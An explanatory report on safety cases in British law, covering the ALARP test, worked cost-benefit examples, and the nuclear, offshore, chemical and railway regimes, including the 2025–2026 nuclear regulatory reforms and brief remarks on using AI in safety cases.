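# Safety Cases in British Regulation and at the US Food and Drug Administration, and What They Offer AI Regulation

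## What a safety case is and how British law judges risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that makes or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or customer decides whether it is good enough for the activity to go ahead. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in the 1950s. It spread to oil platforms, chemical plants, railways, air traffic services and military equipment, and later to cars and hospital software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken up the idea for infusion pumps. Some researchers now propose it as a model for regulating artificial intelligence (AI), where the technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed technical rules.

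### The definition and its parts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". This definition comes from the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard for the equipment it buys. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) uses the same definition.

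The claim is what the author has to establish, here that the system is acceptably safe. "Acceptably" implies that some risk will remain, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. The evidence consists of facts such as test results, analyses and maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Without it, a safety case would be only a collection of reports, and the reader couldn't tell which result bears on which danger. The last phrase of the definition limits the case to a particular use and setting, so a case for a helicopter that carries passengers by day over land does not cover the same helicopter at night over the sea.

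The weakest word is probably "compelling". Sujan and colleagues found that many of the sectors they studied had poorly defined criteria for an acceptable demonstration, which leaves much to the individual reviewer's judgement. There is more agreement that the author should show that the organisation has identified all the risks, has put suitable controls in place, and has some way of checking that the controls keep working. Independent safety assessors from outside the team that wrote the case then look for flaws in it.

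Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, said in 1990 that a safety case should first of all assure the operator itself, and that satisfying the regulator came second. Practice seems to have drifted since then. The government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to review nuclear regulation, and its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that safety cases return to their original purpose as documents for use by the duty holder itself (the organisation legally responsible for the risk), in place of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

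### Drawing the argument

Long safety cases run to hundreds of pages, and engineers often draw the argument as a diagram so that readers can see its structure. The two dominant notations in Britain are Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces both to research in the 1990s, the first at the University of York and the second at the consultancy Adelard. Both groups built on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described how people reason in ordinary life, where mathematical proof is rarely available.

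In a safety case for an electric kettle in an office kitchen, the top claim might be that the kettle is acceptably safe for adult staff making hot drinks. Three smaller claims support it: the kettle will not give anyone an electric shock, it will not boil dry and start a fire, and it is unlikely to scald anyone. The two notations label the parts of this argument differently.

| Piece of the kettle case | Goal Structuring Notation | Claims-Arguments-Evidence |
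|---|---|---|
| "The kettle is acceptably safe", and the three smaller claims | Goals | Claims |
| "Deal with each hazard in turn: shock, fire, scalding" | Strategy | Argument |
| An electrician's test record; ten trials of the automatic cut-out; three years of the accident book without a scald | Solutions | Evidence |
| Adult staff, office kitchen | Context | Part of the claim's wording, or a note beside it |

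If the kettle is moved to a nursery, the stated context no longer applies, and the claim about scalding no longer holds. The diagram also has an easily missed gap, because nothing in it shows that shock, fire and scalding are the only hazards. If a cleaner leaves descaling acid in the kettle overnight, the first person to make tea is in danger even though every box in the diagram is correct.

### Goals in place of rules

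Safety cases belong with goal-based law. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, distinguishes goal-based duties from prescriptive ones in its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. Nuclear operators have both kinds. A prescriptive duty fixes either a definite objective, such as a numerical limit on radiation dose, or the means of compliance, such as consulting a named party. A goal-based duty sets a standard in words, usually with some test of reasonableness, and leaves the duty holder to choose how to meet it.

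Under prescriptive rules, a manufacturer demonstrates safety by meeting the regulator's specifications. Sujan and colleagues report that critics say this approach leads to bureaucratic safety management in which people may never properly understand the risk, and that it can hold back industries where technology changes quickly. Goal-setting regulation gives the duty holder more freedom but also makes it responsible for showing that the result is safe, usually through a safety case.

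With this freedom, firms can find it hard to tell when "enough evidence is enough". After firms complained about this, the government published *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles that it drew up with the nuclear industry and its regulators. Some firms had made needlessly cautious decisions because of the uncertainty, and in a few of the case studies the extra caution increased a different risk.

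Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places a general duty on every employer in Great Britain to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends a similar duty to other people whom the work might endanger. The requirement to produce a safety case comes from particular regulations and licences rather than from these sections, but most British safety cases have to meet the same "reasonably practicable" standard. Engineers usually call it ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, treats the two phrases as the same test.

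### What "reasonably practicable" means

The leading authority on the meaning of "reasonably practicable" is a 1949 Court of Appeal decision, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. After a miner's death, the court had to decide whether it would have been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in the mine. HSE quotes the two key passages in its principles for inspectors. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, of averting it, and escapes the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

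Under *Edwards*, a measure goes ahead unless its costs grossly exceed its benefits, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis it goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. The duty holder has to prove that the costs are grossly excessive. HSE concludes that a firm cannot reject a measure because it is too poor to afford it. HSE also concludes that where several options pass the test, the firm must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

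Regulators combine this test with a model that divides risk into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces the model to a 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations. The top region is unacceptable risk, where the activity should not normally continue whatever its benefits. The bottom region is broadly acceptable risk, comparable to the everyday risk of crossing a road. In the middle region, society tolerates the risk for the sake of the activity's benefits, provided that the risk is ALARP.

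Sujan and colleagues describe the bottom region as one where the duty holder need do nothing more. Under ONR's stricter account, the legal duty applies in all three regions, and only how closely the regulator looks changes. A duty holder can therefore break the law even when a risk is broadly acceptable, because it has not made a cheap improvement. A risk can also be unacceptable even when it is as low as reasonably practicable.

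Most hazards are judged without any calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells staff to start from relevant good practice, meaning controls that HSE recognises as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. Where a technology is new or the situation complex, good practice is not enough, and the duty holder has to argue from first principles. ONR reduces that argument to two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why should it not do it? Cost is one possible reason for not doing more.

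### A worked sum

In this invented example, a factory has a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing someone. A new safety measure would cut that chance to 1 in 5,000 and last 20 years.

- Reduction in risk per year: 0.001 − 0.0002 = 0.0008
- Deaths averted over 20 years: 0.0008 × 20 = 0.016
- Benefit at £2 million per death averted: 0.016 × £2,000,000 = £32,000

The courts have never given a number for how far above £32,000 the cost must be before it is grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula. But HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis records rules of thumb: costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. These go back to evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, and ONR repeated them in October 2025. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis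 (CBA) checklist* describes a factor above ten as "unlikely".

| Cost of the measure | Cost ÷ benefit | Public, low risk (factor 2) | Workers (factor 3) | Public, high risk (factor 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | 1.9 | Required | Required | Required |
| £200,000 | 6.3 | Grossly disproportionate | Grossly disproportionate | Required |
| £400,000 | 12.5 | Grossly disproportionate | Grossly disproportionate | Grossly disproportionate |

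The £60,000 measure costs nearly twice what it is worth and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under *Edwards* the factory must install it. At £400,000 the factory has a good argument for refusing. At £200,000, whether it must install the measure depends on who is at risk and how badly.

The £2 million is close to the official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices. Using that figure raises the benefit to about £36,200 and doesn't change any of the answers. However, the checklist still gives a 2003 value of £1,336,800. A duty holder who used it would put the benefit at about £21,400, and could then refuse even the £60,000 measure if the risk to the public was low. HSE explained in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the value is for a reduction in the risk of death, and is not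 what society or a court would put on the life of a real individual.

### Where the sum stops

HSE lets a cost-benefit analysis like this one support an ALARP case, but not make the case by itself. The analysis cannot override a specific statutory duty, or justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering. It can justify departing from relevant good practice only if the alternative is at least as effective. If other factories routinely fit the £400,000 measure and HSE recognises it as good practice for such machines, the table above does not justify leaving it out.

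The inputs are also uncertain, and HSE warns in the checklist that some may be out by a factor of three or more. If the machine is three times as dangerous as the factory thinks, both before and after the change, the benefit rises to £96,000 and the £400,000 measure costs about four times its benefit. The factory could still justify refusing the measure under the factor for workers, but not under the factor of ten.

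The difficulty is worse for rare catastrophes. HSE's checklist uses the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year over a 25-year life. Eliminating that risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values, so even with a factor of ten the company might have to spend only about £93,000. Both sums depend on the 1 in 100,000 figure, which comes from analysis because no plant runs long enough for anyone to observe it.

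Sujan and colleagues describe critics who believe safety measures should eliminate risk regardless of cost, because anything less treats a preventable accident as acceptable. HSE replies that nobody can remove all risk from an activity without stopping it. This factual claim is hard to dispute, but it offers little to people who live beside a chemical plant and never chose its risks.

Lawyers and ministers have pressed for a less demanding test. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* recounts that one judgment in *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case, called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up the point in November 2025 and recommended a test of plain proportionality, under which the £60,000 measure might well not be required. The government accepted the principle of all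 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, though Minhinick (2026), in *Building our nuclear nation*, notes that it will pursue some by other means. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* says the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that it means to keep the phrase. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that by 30 September 2026 some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. HSE has been reviewing its own ALARP guidelines for inspectors since at least June 2025.

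### The "six industries"

Writers on safety cases often refer to six British industries: nuclear, petrochemicals, railways, civil aviation, defence and road vehicles. The grouping comes from *Using Safety Cases in Industry and Healthcare* (2012), a study for a charity, the Health Foundation, which wanted to know what hospitals could learn from other sectors. Sujan and colleagues developed the study into their 2016 paper.

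The research is older than either date. Between January and March 2011, experts in each industry wrote rapid narrative reviews of the literature to a common template. Two other experts checked each review, and participants at a workshop in March discussed the results. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that a rapid review can miss material and introduce bias. They also looked only at areas where safety cases already played an important part, so the study describes practice well but has little to compare it with. Some of those involved had a stake in the method, though Sujan and colleagues are frank about failures. Tim Kelly, for example, a co-author of the 2016 paper, did much of the early York research behind Goal Structuring Notation.

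Whether a safety case is required, and by whom, varies across the six industries. The law requires safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore platforms, and it requires operators of major chemical sites to produce an equivalent called a safety report. Railway companies came under safety case regulations in 1994, but later law has replaced those regulations. In defence, the Ministry of Defence is the customer and requires safety cases through its procurement standard and internal rules. In civil aviation, providers of air traffic services use safety cases to win regulatory approval, but aircraft certification does not use them. For road vehicles, Sujan and colleagues identify the source as ISO 26262, an international engineering standard.

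## Nuclear sites, oil platforms and chemical plants

Britain's strictest safety case regimes cover nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas platforms and large chemical plants. Each was a response to an accident: a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and the release of a toxic cloud from a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Nuclear and offshore operators need the regulator's permission to operate, whereas an established chemical plant may keep operating unless the regulator stops it.

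| | Nuclear site | Offshore installation | Large chemical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Building or running a nuclear installation; later, modifications that affect safety | Operating in British waters | Holding dangerous substances above a set quantity |
| Author | Site licensee | Operator or owner | Operator |
| Regulator's decision | Licence, then permission for particular steps | Acceptance of the case | Conclusions on the report |
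| If the case falls short | The activity may not go ahead | The installation may not operate | The regulator can prohibit operation |
| Renewal | Periodic review, usually every ten years | Thorough review at least every five years | Review at least every five years |

### Nuclear sites

In October 1957 one of the reactors at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, caught fire. The reactors made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. The fire spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. The Atomic Energy Authority both ran the reactors and judged their safety. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, which required commercial reactors to have a licence and led to a separate inspectorate. The Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, so the new system did not at first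 cover Windscale.

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 is the basis of the present law. Nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and ONR can attach conditions to it. There are 36 standard conditions. Most of them are goal-based, as ONR explains in its inspection guide on safety documentation. Four of them do most to shape the safety case:

- Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning.
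- Condition 15 requires the licensee to review and reassess those cases periodically.
- Condition 22 requires it to control modifications and experiments, and to grade them by their importance for safety. ONR can insist on agreeing to the most important ones first.
- Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for operations, which must identify the limits that keep the plant safe. These limits are called operating rules.

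The operating rules turn the conditions assumed in a safety case into limits that staff must follow. Suppose a safety case shows that a reactor can survive a pump failure if the coolant is below a certain temperature when the pump fails. Keeping the coolant below that temperature becomes an operating rule. If staff let it get hotter, the licensee has breached its licence even if no pump fails, because the safety case doesn't cover a plant in that state.

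Inspectors judge a safety case against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. ONR published a draft of a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026 edition), for consultation in July 2026. The draft describes the case as a layered set of documents, with the main safety claims in a header document and the arguments and evidence beneath it. At the design stage the case may be mostly a statement of intent. By the time the plant operates, it should also cover procedures, maintenance, training and emergency planning. Most of the principles have no legal force, and a licensee may argue its case another way if the result is equally safe.

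ONR's inspectors check only a sample of the safety case, and look harder where the hazard is high or the design is new. If they are not satisfied, ONR can withhold permission for the next step, such as loading fuel, and can order a running plant to shut down. Operating without a licence, or in breach of its conditions, is a criminal offence.

An earlier guide from ONR gave inspectors an appendix on common problems with safety cases. ONR now stresses the problems of complexity, duplication and writing for the regulator instead of the operator. It replaced two guides with one shorter guide in June 2026, as it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). Under the draft principles, safety cases should use plain language, cite references that readers can get hold of, and give an honest account of weaknesses as well as strengths. The principles also include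 a warning that a safety case does not make an installation safe unless the licensee does what the case requires.

### Offshore platforms

On 6 July 1988, the day shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. The night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Liquid gas leaked past the plate and exploded, and the fire burst the gas pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

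Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations. Cullen found that the permit system, which should have told the night shift about the valve, had broken down, and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal such failings. His main remedy was to require a safety case for every installation, in which the operator would show that it had a working system for managing safety, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that the crew would have a refuge and a way off the platform. Cullen also wanted HSE to take over safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production.

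The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made safety cases a legal requirement and gave existing installations until November 1995 to have theirs accepted. The government replaced the regulations in 2005 and again in 2015, the second time to implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. The number of regulations grew from 17 in the 1992 version to 41 in the 2015 version. They still cover major accidents, such as fires, explosions and structural collapse, rather than everyday injuries, and the 2015 version added major environmental incidents.

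HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator examine the case together. They accept it if they are satisfied with the operator's approach to major accidents, assuming that the operator does what the case describes. The operator remains responsible for safety. The installation is not allowed to operate without acceptance, so the operator usually revises the case to meet the regulators' objections well before any formal refusal.

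The regulations also require independent verification. The operator must list the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one, such as gas detectors and shutdown valves. Competent people independent of the operator's line management then check that these parts are suitable and stay in good condition. These checks can show whether a valve works on the platform, which the regulator cannot establish by reading the safety case.

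Under the 1992 regulations, operators had to resubmit the case every three years. Since the 2005 regulations, an accepted case has remained in force, but the operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years and have it accepted again before making any major change.

People in the industry soon reversed Cullen's order, which put the operator first and the regulator second. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the role and content of the safety case*, described the safety case's prime purpose as showing the regulator that the company has effective means of operating safely. The length of the documents suggests that this view prevailed. Offshore cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*, and very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. The Forum adds that companies are reluctant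 to revise them because a revision reopens questions already settled with the regulator.

### Chemical plants

The Seveso accident led to a European directive on major accident hazards in 1982. Its British successor is the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, whose requirements depend on how much of a dangerous substance a site holds. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine falls into the lower tier, and its operator must have a written policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes the site enters the upper tier, and the operator must also write a safety report.

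The report describes the site and its surroundings and sets out the accidents that could happen there, with their likelihood and consequences. The operator must show that it has taken the measures necessary to prevent those accidents and to limit the harm if one occurs. It must also have a safety management system and an on-site emergency plan, and give the local authority the information it needs to plan for emergencies outside the site.

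HSE and the environmental regulator examine the report jointly as the competent authority, with ONR taking HSE's place on nuclear sites. They send the operator their conclusions but do not accept or approve the report. The operator of a new site must wait for the conclusions before starting work, but an existing plant keeps running during the review. A chemical plant can therefore keep operating even if the review of its revised report takes a year, whereas a new offshore platform would stand idle for a year if the review of its case took that long.

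The competent authority must prohibit operation if the measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are seriously deficient, and it may do so if the operator has not submitted its report on time. But it has to find a serious deficiency before it can prohibit operation on the first ground, while an offshore regulator can decline to accept a case it finds unconvincing.

Goal-setting was hard at first for both regulators and companies. HSE acknowledged that the COMAH regime brought new difficulties, particularly over what counted as "reasonably practicable". Sujan and colleagues report that industries moving to goal-setting needed detailed guidance from their regulators. They also found that inexperience can lead companies to write safety cases that are too complex, lack focus and serve mainly to satisfy the regulator.

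### Why nuclear safety cases grew

The nuclear industry has the same fault, and inexperience cannot explain it, because the industry has written safety cases for longer than anyone. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, suggests that a company accepts an extra safety measure or another round of analysis because it expects an argument with the regulator to cost more. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to resist. Inspectors may then treat the extra measure as good practice and expect it of the next plant. Companies and regulators both hire consultants to cope with the growing documents, and the consultants have no incentive to shorten them.

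The taskforce supported this with examples. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for assessment, some ONR inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool. They cited a rule at Sizewell B, a reactor of a different type, that a load could be lifted no higher than 30 centimetres. One alternative they raised would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. The dispute took much time and money before ONR accepted the original design. In another case, a company decided against modular manufacturing because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked.

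Readers cannot check these stories, because the taskforce chose not to cite the evidence behind its case studies so that contributors could speak freely. The stories also fit a milder reading, in which ONR listens to companies' arguments. For example, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for a less demanding approach to earthquake protection on a new building. It got one, saving about £94 million and nine months.

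The taskforce recommended returning safety cases to the duty holders by shortening the documents and having the people closest to the hazards lead the removal of needless checks. It wanted regulators to challenge added complexity as well as missing analysis. It also proposed creating a single Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make major decisions and settle disputes between regulators, and merging ONR with the military nuclear safety regulator.

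In its March 2026 response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the government promised concise safety cases that duty holders own and understand, and gave the industry until summer 2027 to adopt the new methods fully. The commission should be working by summer 2028 and the merger complete by the end of that year. Mike Finnerty, the chief nuclear inspector, told S&P Global in *‘Real urgency’ for increased regulatory certainty* (2026) that the safety case reset would require regulators and industry to change their mindset. That seems right if the taskforce's diagnosis is correct, because a shorter guide does not make it cheaper for a company to argue with its inspector.

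### Who decides what risk is tolerable

The taskforce also wanted the government, and not the regulator, to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. ONR puts numbers on the boundaries between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk. For a member of the public near a site in normal operation, the upper boundary is the legal limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) of radiation a year. The lower one has been 0.02 mSv, which the taskforce traced to a short calculation:

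- HSE treats a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year as broadly acceptable for the public.
- The standard model of radiation harm assumes that each sievert adds 5% to a person's risk of death, and that the risk stays proportional however small the dose.
- 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. The taskforce concluded that the 0.02 mSv figure was far too strict. ONR had meant it as the point where inspectors should stop asking companies to do more, but companies and inspectors had come to treat it as a target. People may reasonably accept less risk from a power station than from the rocks under their homes, so the comparison with natural radiation does not by itself show that the figure is too strict.

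The taskforce recommended a formal direction to ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. The government instead asked an expert panel to consider this by June 2026, and ruled out changes to the legal dose limits or to the standard model. In its response, the government also said that the 0.02 mSv figure leads to upgrades with no health benefit. Under the standard model, however, even a tiny reduction in dose brings some benefit, so the better argument is that the benefit is too small to justify the cost.

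In July 2026, without waiting for the panel, ONR consulted on replacing the lower boundaries with "regulatory focus levels", most of which would be five times higher (ONR, 2026).

| Dose to | Old level (mSv) | Proposed level (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Site employee who does not work with radiation, normal operation, per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Anyone off the site, normal operation, per year | 0.02 | 0.1 |
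| Anyone on the site, in a fault the design must withstand | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Anyone off the site, in a fault the design must withstand | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Once a plant meets these levels, inspectors should not seek further improvements. A dose of 0.1 mSv a year is a tenth of the legal limit. By the calculation above, it corresponds to a risk of 5 in 1,000,000, which is five times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. ONR defends the figure on other grounds, including the doses found around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured. It said it would update the framework again once the panel had reported.

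### Objections and progress

Industry leaders welcomed the reforms. Tom Greatrex, who heads the Nuclear Industry Association, called them the best chance in a generation for more proportionate regulation, as World Nuclear News reported in *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026). But Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the changes rest more on assumption than evidence, play down safety risks and never compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect that a less visible motive is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so comparing alternatives was outside its remit, but this does not answer the complaint about safety.

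The prime minister denied in the foreword to the response that the reforms were deregulation. 39 Essex Chambers, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, expects that some risks that would now stop a licence application may become acceptable. Both can be right if the extra caution required now adds almost no safety. The ventilation filters added to Hitachi-GE's reactor are one example, since the taskforce found that they cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. But a few examples cannot show that this is true of the whole system.

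The taskforce also heard concerns that placing ONR under a department that promotes nuclear technology could compromise its independence, but made no recommendation. In its annual report, ONR (2026) announced that its sponsorship would move on 1 August 2026 from the work and pensions department to the energy department, which is responsible for nuclear policy. The move runs counter to Cullen's aim of separating offshore safety from the department responsible for oil production, although ONR remains a statutory body that makes its own safety decisions. The government also plans to let ONR take account of economic growth, climate and national security.

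The Centre for British Progress found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by the end of September 2026, Wangmo reported. The regulators have moved faster on what they control. ONR has begun to act as lead regulator on projects that involve several agencies, and has published a policy explaining that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR told the chancellor in September it had also set up a forum of chief executives to tackle the behaviour behind needless delay. A panel chaired by the science minister, Lord Vallance, meets every three months to oversee the programme, as ONR announced in *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). ONR plans to publish the final version of its principles by the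 end of 2026.

### AI in nuclear safety cases

The draft principles allow companies to use AI in writing a safety case. The owner of the case must oversee the work closely enough to be sure that the material is fit for purpose. Where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis, the case should make this clear. The licensee remains responsible for safety and cannot delegate that responsibility. ONR used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the principles, and has run pilot projects in a closed test environment to assess the potential benefits and risks of AI for a regulator.

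AI that helps to run a plant is a harder problem, because the safety case has to show that the AI will behave safely. The draft has a section on "programmable safety systems", ONR's term for systems that use either conventional computers or programmable hardware. These systems already need special evidence about their software. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found only a few published attempts to build a safety case for AI in high-hazard industries, and the two they cite concern hypothetical systems. They expect the traditional approach to have difficulty providing the certainty that nuclear applications require. They also warn that AI could weaken the skills of operators and regulators, who are relied on to notice when a safety case no longer matches the plant.

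## Railways and civil aviation

A nuclear site or an oil platform has a single operator, which can describe all of it in one safety case. Trains and aircraft depend on several organisations. A train company runs over another company's track and obeys its signals, and an airline relies on air traffic controllers it does not employ. British railway companies wrote safety cases for their entire operations from 1994 until 2006, when safety certificates replaced them. Engineers still write safety cases for new signalling. In civil aviation, air traffic service providers must argue that each change to their systems is safe, while aircraft manufacturers must meet detailed technical requirements.

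### The break-up of British Rail

In November 1987 a fire on a wooden escalator at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people. In December 1988 a loose wire left over from re-signalling work stopped a signal near Clapham Junction from turning red, and one train ran into the back of another, killing 35. According to Sujan and colleagues, the public inquiries led to fundamental changes in how railways assessed risk and managed safety.

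The government then split up British Rail, which had run both the trains and the track. From 1994 a new company, Railtrack, controlled the track and signals, and other companies came to run the trains. Because a badly maintained train can damage the track and a badly placed signal can mislead a driver, neither Railtrack nor a train company could show that its own operation was safe without knowing what the other did.

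The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 set up a chain of acceptance. The "infrastructure controller", which on the main line was Railtrack, wrote a safety case for HSE to accept. Each train operator then wrote its own case, which the controller had to accept at least 28 days before the trains ran. An operator whose trains used two controllers' tracks needed acceptance from both.

The controller's test was narrower than HSE's. HSE had to be satisfied with the whole case for health and safety, whereas the controller had only to be satisfied that the operator's arrangements, together with those in the other cases the controller had written or accepted, would let the controller meet its own legal duties. For instance, the controller might not need to consider how a train company protected its cleaners from chemicals.

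Most of the required contents were about management. The operator had to explain how it kept its staff competent, supervised contractors, passed safety information to other railway companies and took part in their accident investigations. It also had to follow the procedures in its accepted case. Departing from them was an offence unless following them would have been less safe and there was no time to revise the case. If the controller refused a case, or took unreasonably long over it, the operator could submit it to the Secretary of State.

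Sujan and colleagues consider the controller's review a strength of the regime because it may have made companies commit resources to working together. Critics answered that a unified railway would not have needed the review. Railtrack also had a conflict of interest, since the train companies whose safety cases it judged were its customers.

### HSE takes over the decision

Collisions on the line into Paddington killed seven people at Southall in 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Much of the debate afterwards was about whether the break-up of British Rail had contributed to the collisions by making communication harder.

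The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 made HSE responsible for deciding on every case. The infrastructure controller still scrutinised the train operators' cases but now only made a recommendation, and HSE had to give reasons if it disagreed. The controller also had to commission an independent body to assess each case, including its own, and to audit its own operations and the train operators' at least once a year. If the controller knew that an operator was departing from its case in a way likely to increase the risk of serious injury, it had to tell HSE within seven days. Companies had to let the public inspect their accepted cases, apart from confidential or security-sensitive material.

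The collisions also revived an argument about the cost of Automatic Train Protection, which applies the brakes if a driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. British Rail's cost-benefit analysis had suggested that fitting the system across the network would cost far more than it was worth. Sujan and colleagues note that the decision not to fit it drew heavy criticism. At Ladbroke Grove a train passed a red signal, the error the system is designed to catch. Ministers had already made the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 before that crash, and no longer left each company to judge what was reasonably practicable. The regulations required train protection by a fixed date and allowed a simpler, cheaper version.

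### Certificates in place of safety cases

Britain replaced the railway safety case in 2006 to implement a European directive creating a common system of safety certificates. Under the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, nobody may run a train on the main line without a safety management system and a current safety certificate. A safety management system is the set of policies, targets, risk assessments, training, audits and emergency plans that a company uses to control risk. Companies that manage track or stations need a safety authorisation, which is equivalent to the certificate. In the same year, responsibility for railway safety passed from HSE to the railways' economic regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road.

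| | 1994 | 2000 | 2006 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a train operator submits | Safety case | Safety case | Summary of its safety management system |
| Who decides | Infrastructure controller | HSE | Office of Rail and Road |
| Role of the company that runs the track | Accepts or refuses | Commissions an assessment and makes a recommendation | May comment within 28 days |
| Renewal | Thorough review at least every three years | Thorough review every three years, unless HSE sets another interval | New certificate at least every five years |

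The Office of Rail and Road's *A Guide to ROGS* describes the application process. The applicant consults its safety representatives and sends copies of the application to trade unions, passenger groups and the companies whose operations connect with its own. The regulator has four months to decide. Its assessors list the points that need more evidence, and the applicant responds until the assessors are satisfied or the regulator refuses the application. If the applicant has never run trains, the assessors also examine a selection of its actual procedures and may inspect the site.

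Much of the old regime survived. A company still needs permission before it starts operating, and it must apply again before a substantial change such as moving from freight to passengers. It can still appeal to the Secretary of State. The safety cases of 1994 had also mainly described management, so replacing them changed less than the new name suggests.

The larger change was that no company now has the authority that Railtrack had over the others. Instead, the companies have a general duty to cooperate. Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, objected that train operators would no longer have to comply with its safety case. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) replied that keeping that requirement would have been contrary to the directive, which treats all the companies as equal partners in a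 shared system.

The regulator can revoke a certificate only if the company is failing to meet the certificate's conditions and the failure creates a significant safety risk. It regards revocation as a last resort because suspending trains or changing operators can itself be dangerous. It usually relies on enforcement notices under the 1974 Act instead. Tramways, and railways that run no faster than 25 miles per hour, need a safety management system but no certificate. Most heritage steam railways fall into this group.

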